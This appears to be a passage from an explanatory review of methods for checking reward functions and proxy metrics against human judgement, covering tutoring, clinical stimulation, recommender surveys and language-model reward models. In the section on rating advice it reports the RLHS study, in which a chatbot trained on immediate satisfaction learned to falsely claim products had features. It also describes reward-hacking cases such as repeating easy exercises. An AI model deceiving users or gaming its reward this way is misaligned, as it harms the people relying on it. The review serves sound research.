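*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) learns tutoring policies from old records, but it estimates each student's characteristics from the complete record. This is a practical obstacle because new students don't have a complete record yet. FPS avoids the problem by using only the first logs. The 2026 paper also reports that estimators disagree more when a new policy differs greatly from the old one, and it recommends deliberately varying the choices when collecting records.

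### Does a personal choice beat one good policy?

Different people can benefit by different amounts from the same policy without needing different policies. If one tutoring policy raises weak students' scores by 20 points and strong students' by 5, but every alternative is worse for both groups, everyone should get that policy. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, provide a way to check. They estimate

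benefit = average outcome of the best personalised policy − average outcome of the best single policy

The test uses one part of the data to learn both policies and another part to compare them, and repeats this over many random splits. Comparing them on separate data matters because a personalised policy can easily look good on the data that produced it.

Li and Brunskill first tried the test on records from a job-training programme, after changing some wages so that personalisation would help, and found a benefit of about $10 a week. They then applied it to a real trial in which 647 people with chronic depression received a drug, psychotherapy or both, and found no significant benefit from personalising the treatment. A simpler test that divided the data only once would have shown a benefit in 8% of random divisions. FPS's tutoring results need a check of this kind, but it would probably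 be inconclusive because the two smallest subgroups have so few students.

Another option is to try a new policy briefly and combine the results with complete records of the old one. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) tested this in simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment. Trials lasting a tenth of the full treatment period were enough for accurate estimates, even though the method's main assumption probably did not hold. In a real patient, a short trial would reveal an early bad reaction but could miss one that appears after it ends.

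The clinical work at Duke continued, and Gao's dissertation reports that, in a study with five participants, the evaluation methods could identify high-performing stimulation policies before clinical testing.

The tutoring group has since tested a policy in class that instead learned to imitate the choices of successful earlier students (*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam, 2026). It lets new students decide how to approach each problem and intervenes only when its own choice would differ. Students using it had significantly higher final scores and learning gains than students using an expert-designed policy that didn't adapt to them. They also did better, after adjustment for starting scores, than students using a reinforcement-learning policy trained on many more records. The new policy overrode students less than half as often as that one did. The comparisons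 used one-sided tests, which make a positive result easier to reach.

Islam also developed a method that divides each episode's quality rank among its decisions, much as Gao and colleagues divided the human return among steps. It outperformed earlier imitation methods on recorded data from hospitals and the tutoring program. But the policy in the classroom test used a simpler method without this step, so its success is not evidence that dividing up outcomes improves learning.

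## How can a reward be checked against human judgement before training?

Designers often judge a reward by training a policy on it, a method that *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as expensive and noisy. A cheaper check is to ask people which of two recorded trajectories they prefer, then see whether the reward gives that trajectory the higher return.

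### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues express this agreement as a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares some or all of the possible pairs in a set of trajectories. For each pair, the designers then calculate which trajectory has the higher return under their reward and discount factor. The coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

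σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 when the two rankings agree fully and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a teacher ranks four recorded courses from the tutoring program, and the designers are considering two rewards. One gives a point for every correct answer, and the other gives half a point for a correct answer if the student had a hint and a full point otherwise.

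| Course, best first | Correct without a hint | Correct after a hint | Return, full points | Return, half points after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 14 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| X | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Z | 2 | 18 | 20 | 11 |

The four courses make six pairs. If a hinted answer earns a full point, W correctly ranks above X and Y, X and Y tie, and Z wrongly ranks above the other three, so the coefficient is (2 − 3)/√(6 × 5), or −0.18. If it earns half a point, only Y and Z are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If it earns a quarter of a point, Z's score falls to 6.5, below Y's 9, and the coefficient reaches 1.

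A teacher provides the ranking here because a student takes the course only once. In the brain-stimulation study, we can rank each patient's six policies by the human return. For patient 2, the reward orders eight of the 15 pairs correctly and seven incorrectly, which gives a coefficient of 0.07. Four of the seven errors involve the policy with by far the worst human return. A coefficient this low would have been a good reason to revise the reward before training more policies on it.

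People can also compare mixtures of outcomes, which matters when a policy takes risks. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. This reward ranks the three trips as most people would. But a car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 4 points, more than the parked car's 0. Adding this mixture to the list lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67, because people rank the risky car below the parked one. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points for the reward to do the same.

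None of this requires knowing the true reward. The coefficient stays the same if the designers multiply the reward by a positive number or add potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start in the same state. If one student begins the course far ahead of another, shaping can reverse the order of their returns, which can change the coefficient even though the best policy stays the same.

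The coefficient depends only on the order of the trajectories, so ranking two nearly equal trajectories in the wrong order lowers it as much as ranking a crash above a safe trip.

### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 practitioners and the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues had used. Participants saw two ready-made rewards at a time and picked the one they thought would train the better policy. They made four choices under each of three conditions.

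| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, plus a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The paper reports a 41% relative increase in success rate and a workload lower by a factor of 1.5, though the averages in the table imply a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. Nine of the 11 participants found the information most useful when it included the coefficient.

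However, participants' choices were easier than those in real reward design. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking of the 12 trajectories that participants saw from how long the creature stayed fed, rather than asking an expert. They used the same measure to decide which reward was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, creatures trained with one reward stayed fed for fewer than two steps on average, while those trained with the other stayed fed for about 30 to 52. The study shows that the coefficient helps people avoid a useless reward, but not that it helps them choose between two decent ones.

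In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, and this time one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the participants' final rewards hit the landing pad 63% of the time if the participants had seen the coefficient, and 20% if they had seen only the returns. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points. One policy that always hit the pad and four that never did would produce the same mean and standard error, so one participant may account for all of that group's success.

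Participants who had the coefficient still made 44 adjustments on average. The researchers therefore also trained a reward automatically to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, and policies trained on it landed on the pad 70% of the time. Whether people or an algorithm tune the reward, it can fit one set of comparisons without capturing the preferences behind them, so designers should keep some comparisons aside for a final test.

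How many trajectories people need to rank depends on the task. In the 4 × 4 food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. A consistent person can sort 12 trajectories with at most 30 comparisons. However, the researchers deliberately picked trajectories of varied quality, and a hospital stay can go wrong in many more ways than an episode in the grid, so other uses may require more trajectories.

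### Ranking a chain of policies

Comparing only good trajectories with bad ones can miss errors in how a reward ranks those in between. Suppose a reward correctly ranks the best and worst of five policies but reverses the order of the middle three. Its coefficient is 1 when only the best and worst are compared, but the Spearman correlation between its ranking of all five and the correct one is 0.6.

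Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, fill in the middle without asking people for more comparisons. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient uses pairs of trajectories with the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected. The calculation has five steps:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), which says how good an action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
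2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy in small steps by making actions with a high Q more likely:

   new probability ∝ old probability × exp{[Q(s, a) − average Q under the old policy] / α}

   where a larger α means a smaller step.
4. Run several policies from the resulting chain and calculate their average returns under the reward being checked.
5. Find the Spearman correlation between the order of these returns and the order of the chain, and average it over the starting states.

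In theory, each policy in the chain is better than the one before, provided the preferred trajectories come from a policy that is optimal under the true reward. This holds even though nobody knows the true reward.

Wang and colleagues compared the two coefficients on five rewards in two simulated tasks: opening a locked door in a grid and making a robot run.

| Reward | Pairwise, door | Chain, door | Pairwise, running | Chain, running |
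|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The pairwise coefficient identified only the useless rewards, while the chain also distinguished the flawed rewards from the true one. But this was a narrow test of the pairwise coefficient, because every pair compared a trajectory from one expert policy with one from a single mediocre policy. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories of varied quality, which might well have exposed the same flaws. The chain has the advantage of supplying the intermediate cases without extra work for people.

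It also requires more in other ways. A patient's preference between two mediocre sessions does not show what optimal treatment looks like. Running the chain is easy in a simulator, but in a clinic it would mean trying deliberately mediocre policies on patients. Wang and colleagues graded the five rewards by how they had built them. Training a policy on each would show whether the difference between 0.64 and 0.48 matters in practice.

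### Distances between rewards

Designers who already have a reward they trust can measure how far another one is from it. The best-known measure is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. It removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between them over a fixed set of transitions. The distance is

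D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

Two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. A later measure, DARD, compares rewards only on transitions that can happen, and STARC generalises both measures.

A hospital could use a distance between reward functions to check that a simplified reward is equivalent to the one it replaces. But no trusted reward exists for a patient's own view of the treatment, so designers have to ask for people's judgements instead.

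The distances can also be unreliable in practice. In Wang and colleagues' running task, the shaped version of the true reward should have had a STARC distance of 0 from the original, but the measured distance was 0.67. This was larger than the distance of 0.25 for the reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal.

### Do benchmark scores predict how a language model turns out?

Developers of language models usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with better and worse answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts results in two uses of a reward model.

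A reward model can be used to pick the best of 16 answers written by a language model. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. A reward model can also be used to train a language model. When 17 reward models were each used this way, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. Picking from 16 answers limits the reward model to what the language model already writes, whereas training can move the language model towards answers that no benchmark contains.

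*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their reasons before choosing an answer. The two differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one copy kept improving on tests of maths, coding and conversation while the other's performance collapsed.

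The reward model behind the collapse more often made the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a comforting answer because of its bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for the other reward model. Lai and colleagues therefore count a choice as correct only if the reason is also right. This stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

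Most of that contrast comes from the one reward model that caused the collapse. The correlations seem to cover only seven reward models. Without that one, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy did reasonably well on the others but failed to identify the reward model that developers most needed to avoid.

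Shang and colleagues also found a weak link between accuracy and improvement when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training questions.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether reward models can tell what a particular person wants. Each question has two good answers, but only one meets the needs of the person who asked. The best accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the main test the models had no information about the person, so these scores don't show that reward models are bad at personalising. Adding the person's earlier questions lowered accuracy, but it recovered when a separate program first inferred the person's likely needs from those questions.

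Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the quality of trained policies, whose answers were judged by another language model. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14, but the comparison covers six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 about one time in four. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

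### Repeating the check during training

A high coefficient, like a high correlation, describes recorded behaviour and is little evidence of what training will produce. The tutoring reward that gave a quarter of a point for hinted answers had a coefficient of 1 on the teacher's four courses, but a policy could earn 20 points under it by setting the same easy exercise twenty times. None of the four courses did this, so ranking them could not have revealed the fault.

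The other checks are also limited to the behaviour they are run on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their coefficient supports a reward only within the range of the trajectories provided. For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers, so accuracy on a benchmark of other answers can be misleading.

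Designers can repeat the check during training by periodically collecting new trajectories from the current policy, mixing them with old ones and asking people to rank them. The old ones help because a policy's trajectories can become so alike that people's rankings of them are mostly noise. In the tutoring example, the course of repeated exercises would rank first by points and last by the teacher's judgement, so adding it to the other four would lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.2.

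Lai and colleagues' experiment supports this approach, since regular tests during training revealed the collapse while the reward was still rising. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also advises updating learned reward models as the policy improves. The checks must be frequent, because the expert's scores in Ye and Benton's experiments soon began to fall.

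A small random sample can still miss rare behaviour, which is the problem envelope sampling addresses. If 2% of the new policy's trajectories go badly wrong, a random sample of 12 has a 78% chance of including none of them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict policy quality better than average scores do, which also favours looking for a reward's worst mistakes.

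Repeating the check also can't correct a mistake that people make every time. If a confident tone impresses the people who rank the answers, a reward that favours confidence will pass every time. And when the outcome is a person's own experience, someone has to try each new policy before ranking it, which for a brain implant makes every repetition a small clinical trial.

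## How can a few human reports be combined with many proxy scores?

Once a policy is safe enough to run, designers can observe its results instead of predicting them from old records. They can compute the proxy reward for every episode, but they can usually ask only some of the people how it went. With so few reports, their average is an imprecise estimate of how people fared. The average proxy score is more precise, but it may measure something else. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a way to use both.

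### The corrected average

Suppose the designers ask a random 100 of the tutoring program's 1,100 students to rate the course, and the average rating is 6.8. By chance, those 100 students earned slightly more points on average (13.0) than the other 1,000 (12.6). If each extra point goes with an extra 0.5 in the rating, the sample's average rating is about 0.2 too high, and 6.6 is a better estimate for all 1,100 students.

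With y for reports and x for proxy scores, the calculation is

estimate = ȳₙ − λ(x̄ₙ − x̄_N)

Here ȳₙ and x̄ₙ are averages over the n people who gave a report, and x̄_N is the proxy's average over the N others. The multiple λ converts points into ratings and is 0.5 in the example. The original method sets λ to 1, which suits a proxy that already predicts the rating. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) choose λ from the data.

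This estimate is unbiased for any proxy, even one unrelated to the ratings, as long as the n people are a random sample and λ is fixed. Then x̄ₙ and x̄_N have the same expected value, so the bracket averages zero over repeated samples and the estimate's expected value is the true average rating.

The proxy's quality affects only the precision. For a fixed λ, the variance of the estimate is

σ_y²/n − 2λ · cov(x, y)/n + λ²σ_x² · (1/n + 1/N)

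The first term is the variance of the plain average. The second is what the proxy saves, and the third is the noise it brings in. The sum is smallest when

λ = cov(x, y) / [σ_x² · (1 + n/N)]

Substituting this value gives the formula that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use to plan studies:

variance = (σ_y²/n) · [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between reports and proxy scores. When N is much larger than n, the last factor is close to 1 − ρ², so the share of reports saved is about ρ².

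| Correlation | Reports saved | Reports that do the work of 100 | Narrowing of the interval if the number of reports stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3% | 97 | 2% |
| 0.61 | 37% | 63 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19 | 56% |

The correlation in the top row is roughly the one between points and test gains in the final year of the tutoring study. At that correlation, scoring thousands of extra students by points would let the designers collect three fewer reports per hundred. A negative correlation helps as much as a positive one of the same size, because λ is then negative too.

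A weak proxy does no harm if the designers know the best λ, which is zero for a useless proxy, but they have to estimate λ from the same few reports. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with normally distributed data and a very large N, the corrected average beats the plain one only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A correlation of 0.18 therefore requires at least 33 reports. With 15 reports, the corrected average would have about 4% more variance than the plain one. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same reports to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. Using half the reports for each step avoids this, but raises the minimum at a correlation of 0.18 to 66 reports.

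How much a proxy reduces the number of human reports needed depends on its correlation with those reports across episodes of the policy being judged. To compare two policies, designers collect reports from each and calculate a separate corrected average for each, so the correlation within each policy matters. The lesson-page reward's correlation of 0.68 with human ratings would reduce the number of ratings needed by 46%, but the reduction could be much smaller within one model's pages.

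### When people choose whether to answer

The guarantee depends on a random sample, but people choose whether to answer a survey. Suppose 600 of 1,000 students finish the course and 400 quit. Of those who finish, 30% answer the survey, with an average rating of 8. Of those who quit, 5% answer, with an average of 3. The 200 answers average 7.5, but if the students who answered are typical of their groups, the average for all 1,000 students is 6.0.

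The standard remedy is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. An answer from someone who finished then counts 3.3 times and an answer from someone who quit counts 20 times, which brings the average to 6.0. The weighted average is less precise because 20 people who quit now represent 400. The 200 answers are only about as informative as 100 from a random sample.

Weighting can be combined with a proxy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic point out that their method is closely related to an estimator for missing data, which in this setting is

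estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answered / p) · (report − prediction)

The second average also runs over everyone, "answered" is 1 or 0, and p is the probability of answering. Suppose the proxy predicts a 7 for students who finish and a 5 for those who quit. The average prediction is 6.2, the weighted errors average −0.2, and the estimate is again 6.0. Like doubly robust estimation from old records, this method needs only the probabilities or the predictions to be right, not both. Neither corrects the estimate if the students who answer differ from the rest in some unrecorded way that affects their ratings, for example if only the angriest of those who quit reply.

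The video platform Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views. A billion views could still produce close to 100,000 answers, enough to estimate the share of satisfied answers to within about 0.3 percentage points. The main uncertainty therefore comes from who answers, and collecting more answers in the same way would not reduce it.

Li and colleagues mention response weighting as earlier work. In their experiment at Kuaishou, the rise in satisfied answers could partly reflect a change in who answered, because a new ranking changes which videos people watch long enough to see the question. Weighting the answers in both versions of the app by the probability of response would reduce this doubt.

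Chang and colleagues also describe survey answers as sparse and subject to selection bias, and cite a 2020 study that improved its estimates of satisfaction by modelling who responds. Their YouTube model skips missing answers during training instead of wrongly counting them as negative, but it still learns about satisfaction only from people who answered. They also cite two 2025 papers on survey-trained ranking systems. One found that survey answers can reveal interests that watch time, likes and shares miss, and the other used surveys to predict bad experiences as well as satisfaction.

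### Automatic judges with a human sample

When people rate texts rather than their own experience, evaluators choose the texts and can easily draw a random sample. This makes the corrected average well suited to evaluating language models, where another model often scores every answer.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this correction on six sets of machine translations that people had already rated in full. They used the human ratings for only 20 to 200 passages, added automatic scores for 800 more, and estimated the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. Intervals based only on one language-model judge's scores were very narrow, but contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When the human ratings were used to correct the scores, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals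 were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

They also measured the benefit of having both systems translate the same passages. Using separate passages for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Designers can get this benefit with translations or tweets, but not with a course that each student takes only once.

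A judge that agrees well with people can still produce a false result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six language models grade 860 essays by US students who were learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between essays on the four topics (p = 0.47). The models' average grades showed a significant difference (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Yet their agreement with a sample of human grades, measured by kappa, was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

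Arawjo then corrected the grades with 30 human-rated essays per topic, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of those essays, the corrected analysis produced a false difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis of the human ratings alone.

In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings were often most common when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one group produces a statistically significant difference. Evaluators should therefore apply the correction even when agreement is high.

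Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge scores and human ratings, which is a correlation of about 0.63, and advises against using a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2. At 0.4, 30 human ratings and 300 judge scores per group give about the same precision as 47 human ratings alone. Evaluators should adjust the judge's instructions using data separate from the human sample.

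Some judges fall far below these thresholds. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers on the website LMArena. They wanted to estimate how often a version of GPT-4 beat its rivals. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters in 72% of the 5,360 comparisons, but the correlation was only 0.18, and the standard correction brought only a marginal improvement. The GPT-4 model won 76% of the votes, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with the voters more often than GPT-5.2 did.

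Xu and Sun got a larger improvement by using the judge's verdicts only where they were likely to match the voter's. They trained a classifier to predict this from the text alone. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the same filter applies to comparisons with and without human votes.

A judge needs to be checked against human reports more than once. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that evaluators must keep collecting human votes even with a highly accurate judge, although a good judge lets them collect fewer. Continued collection is more important when the judge's scores are also the training reward. Ye and Benton found that agreement between the reward and the expert fell during training, so a correction estimated from an early policy may be badly wrong for a later one.

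The method also offers little to designers who want a language model to fill in the survey on a student's behalf if the model sees only a description of the course. It then predicts the same rating for every student who takes the course, so the average prediction is the same for the sampled students and the rest. The bracket in the formula is therefore zero, and the estimate is just the average of the human reports. Arawjo notes that predictions can help only if they vary with the individual, for instance because the model reads each student's record.

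### Outcomes that arrive months later

All these corrections need some reports on the new policy. If the outcome is an exam a year later, there are none yet. The surrogate index, proposed by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, predicts the late outcome from several short-term measures, using older records that contain both. With S for the short-term measures and X for what the designers knew about each person beforehand, the index is

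μ(S, X) = average late outcome of people in the old records with the same S and X

The estimated effect of the new policy is the average index under the new policy minus the average under the old one.

Suppose that among earlier students, each extra percentage point on the final test was associated with 0.5 extra points on the exam a year later, and each extra point of course rating with 2 extra exam points. If the new policy raises test scores by 6 percentage points and ratings by 0.5 points, the index predicts an exam gain of (6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 4 points.

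*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind such a prediction. The new policy must be assigned at random, or in a way that is equivalent to random once X is known. The relation between S and the late outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Once S and X are known, knowing the policy must not help predict the outcome, which requires the policy to affect the outcome only through the short-term measures. If the new policy also makes students dependent on hints, and this lowers their exam scores by 5 points without affecting test scores or ratings, the true effect is a loss of 1 point, an example of the surrogate paradox.

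Adding more short-term measures leaves fewer ways for a policy to affect the long-term outcome without changing those measures, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can fail even when no such ways remain. For example, motivated students score well on the test and also keep studying afterwards, so some of the benefit that the old records appear to show from higher scores is due to motivation. A policy that raises scores without raising motivation will then achieve less than the index predicts. Assigning the policy at random doesn't solve this, because the relation between scores and later outcomes still comes from comparing different students.

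Athey and colleagues tested the index on nine years of data from a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on long-term average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using all nine years. The index can give a more precise estimate than the outcome it predicts because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the short-term measures. The smaller standard errors don't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

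*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An organisation that has run many experiments can check which short-term measures predicted the long-term results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, did this at Netflix with 1,098 test arms, using the first 14 days of a measure to predict the effect on the same measure at day 63. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports on industry practice, calls this kind of proxy an "autosurrogate". The simplest version multiplies the short-run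 effect by a conversion factor.

The statistical conclusions from 14 days matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time. If most changes have no detectable effect, such high agreement is easy to reach, because both methods will usually show no effect. The index identified 79% of the changes that proved beneficial at day 63 in one analysis and 65% in another, so Netflix would have missed about a fifth to a third of them.

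Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use past experiments to construct the proxy itself. They look for the measure, or weighted mix of measures, whose estimated effect in a new experiment would correlate most strongly with the true long-term effect. For a single proxy and an experiment with n people, that correlation is

quality = r · √[B / (B + W/n)]

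Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. B is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and W/n is the variance due to chance in measuring one of those effects. In the invented figures below, a satisfaction survey follows the long-term outcome more closely than watch time does, but is ten times as noisy.

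| Proxy | r | W/B | Quality with 1,000 people | Quality with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Watch time | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Watch time is the better guide in the small experiment, and the survey is better in the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues also conclude that, in general, the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Their proxies compared well with several simpler choices on past experiments from an industrial recommender.

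The correlation r is calculated across policies, but the corrected average depends on the correlation across people using one policy, so the two methods may favour different proxies.

Estimating r is hard when most past effects are small. If the new version of an app happens to get users who are more enthusiastic than the old version's, both watch time and long-term satisfaction will look better under the new version, even if it changed nothing. Over many such experiments, this will make the measured effects correlate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) deals with this by splitting each experiment's users into separate groups. Analysts can then measure the effect on watch time in one group and on satisfaction in another, so the same enthusiastic users can't raise both.

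## Can people's reports be wrong about what they value?

They can, and collecting more reports of the same kind often won't help. The methods above correct a proxy towards human reports, which makes sense only if the reports measure what the designers want to know. But people may rate a result before they know its consequences, remember only a few moments of it, mistake following an easy explanation for learning, or rate flattery highly. Ratings also contain random noise, but this does less harm because it averages out over many ratings.

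### Rating advice before seeing where it leads

Someone who has just ordered a television can say whether the shop assistant was pleasant, but not yet whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings given at that point. In its simulated marketplace, a customer chooses among three products. The chatbot is given the price and eight features of each. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it.

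The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. If the product meets the requirement, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the shop's cheapest one is $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

A large language model played customers who each visited two shops and said which one's service was more satisfactory. A smaller model, the chatbot, trained on those choices. Satisfaction rose during training to about 4.9 out of 5, while true utility fell to −0.71. Because no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, which left them worse off than buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

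Liang and colleagues then told the simulated customers whether their purchase met the requirement before asking which shop they preferred. With this "hindsight" feedback, utility rose to 0.18 and satisfaction ended at about 3.8. A chatbot can influence what a customer expects of a television but not the television's resolution, so false promises stop being rewarded. In training, a language model can simulate the consequences, so real people don't have to make bad purchases.

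The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person made one simulated purchase and rated the service twice, before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

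The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so anyone who relied on them would have had no reason to avoid the worse one. The first rating correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. If each test covered 100 people, the published p-values imply correlations with magnitudes of about 0.34 and 0.07, respectively. A designer who checked immediate ratings against outcomes while using an honest chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that the ratings were safe to train on.

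The experiment is an easy case for hindsight because the researchers assigned the requirement and a single fact settled whether the purchase met it. Even so, buyers learned only about the product they had bought. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained on hindsight said that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the more expensive one and had no reason to complain, because they never learned about the other.

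Many consequences appear long after people give feedback. Liang and colleagues show that when people give feedback after N steps, the part of the outcome they haven't seen can be as large as γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible total. If each step is a day and the discount factor γ is 0.99, that share is 92% after a week and 2.5% after a year. Asking later helps, but people then have to rely on memory.

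### Remembering the worst and last moments

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) compared patients' pain during a colonoscopy with their memory of it. The 682 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure longer but its ending less painful.

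Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 for the patients with the milder ending and 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, the first group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the second. Yet total pain, estimated by multiplying average pain by average minutes, was about the same, at roughly 97 for the first group and 99 for the second.

Patients' remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.44 with their worst pain and 0.33 with their pain in the last three minutes. The correlation with their average pain was higher, at 0.56, so these patients did not remember only the peak and the end. The correlation with the length of the procedure was only 0.10, even though longer procedures generally involved more total pain.

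Other experiments have also found that people neglect duration. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which most still found painful. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar result for a demanding mental task. The total of people's moment-by-moment ratings did not predict what they remembered, but the average, peak and end ratings all did.

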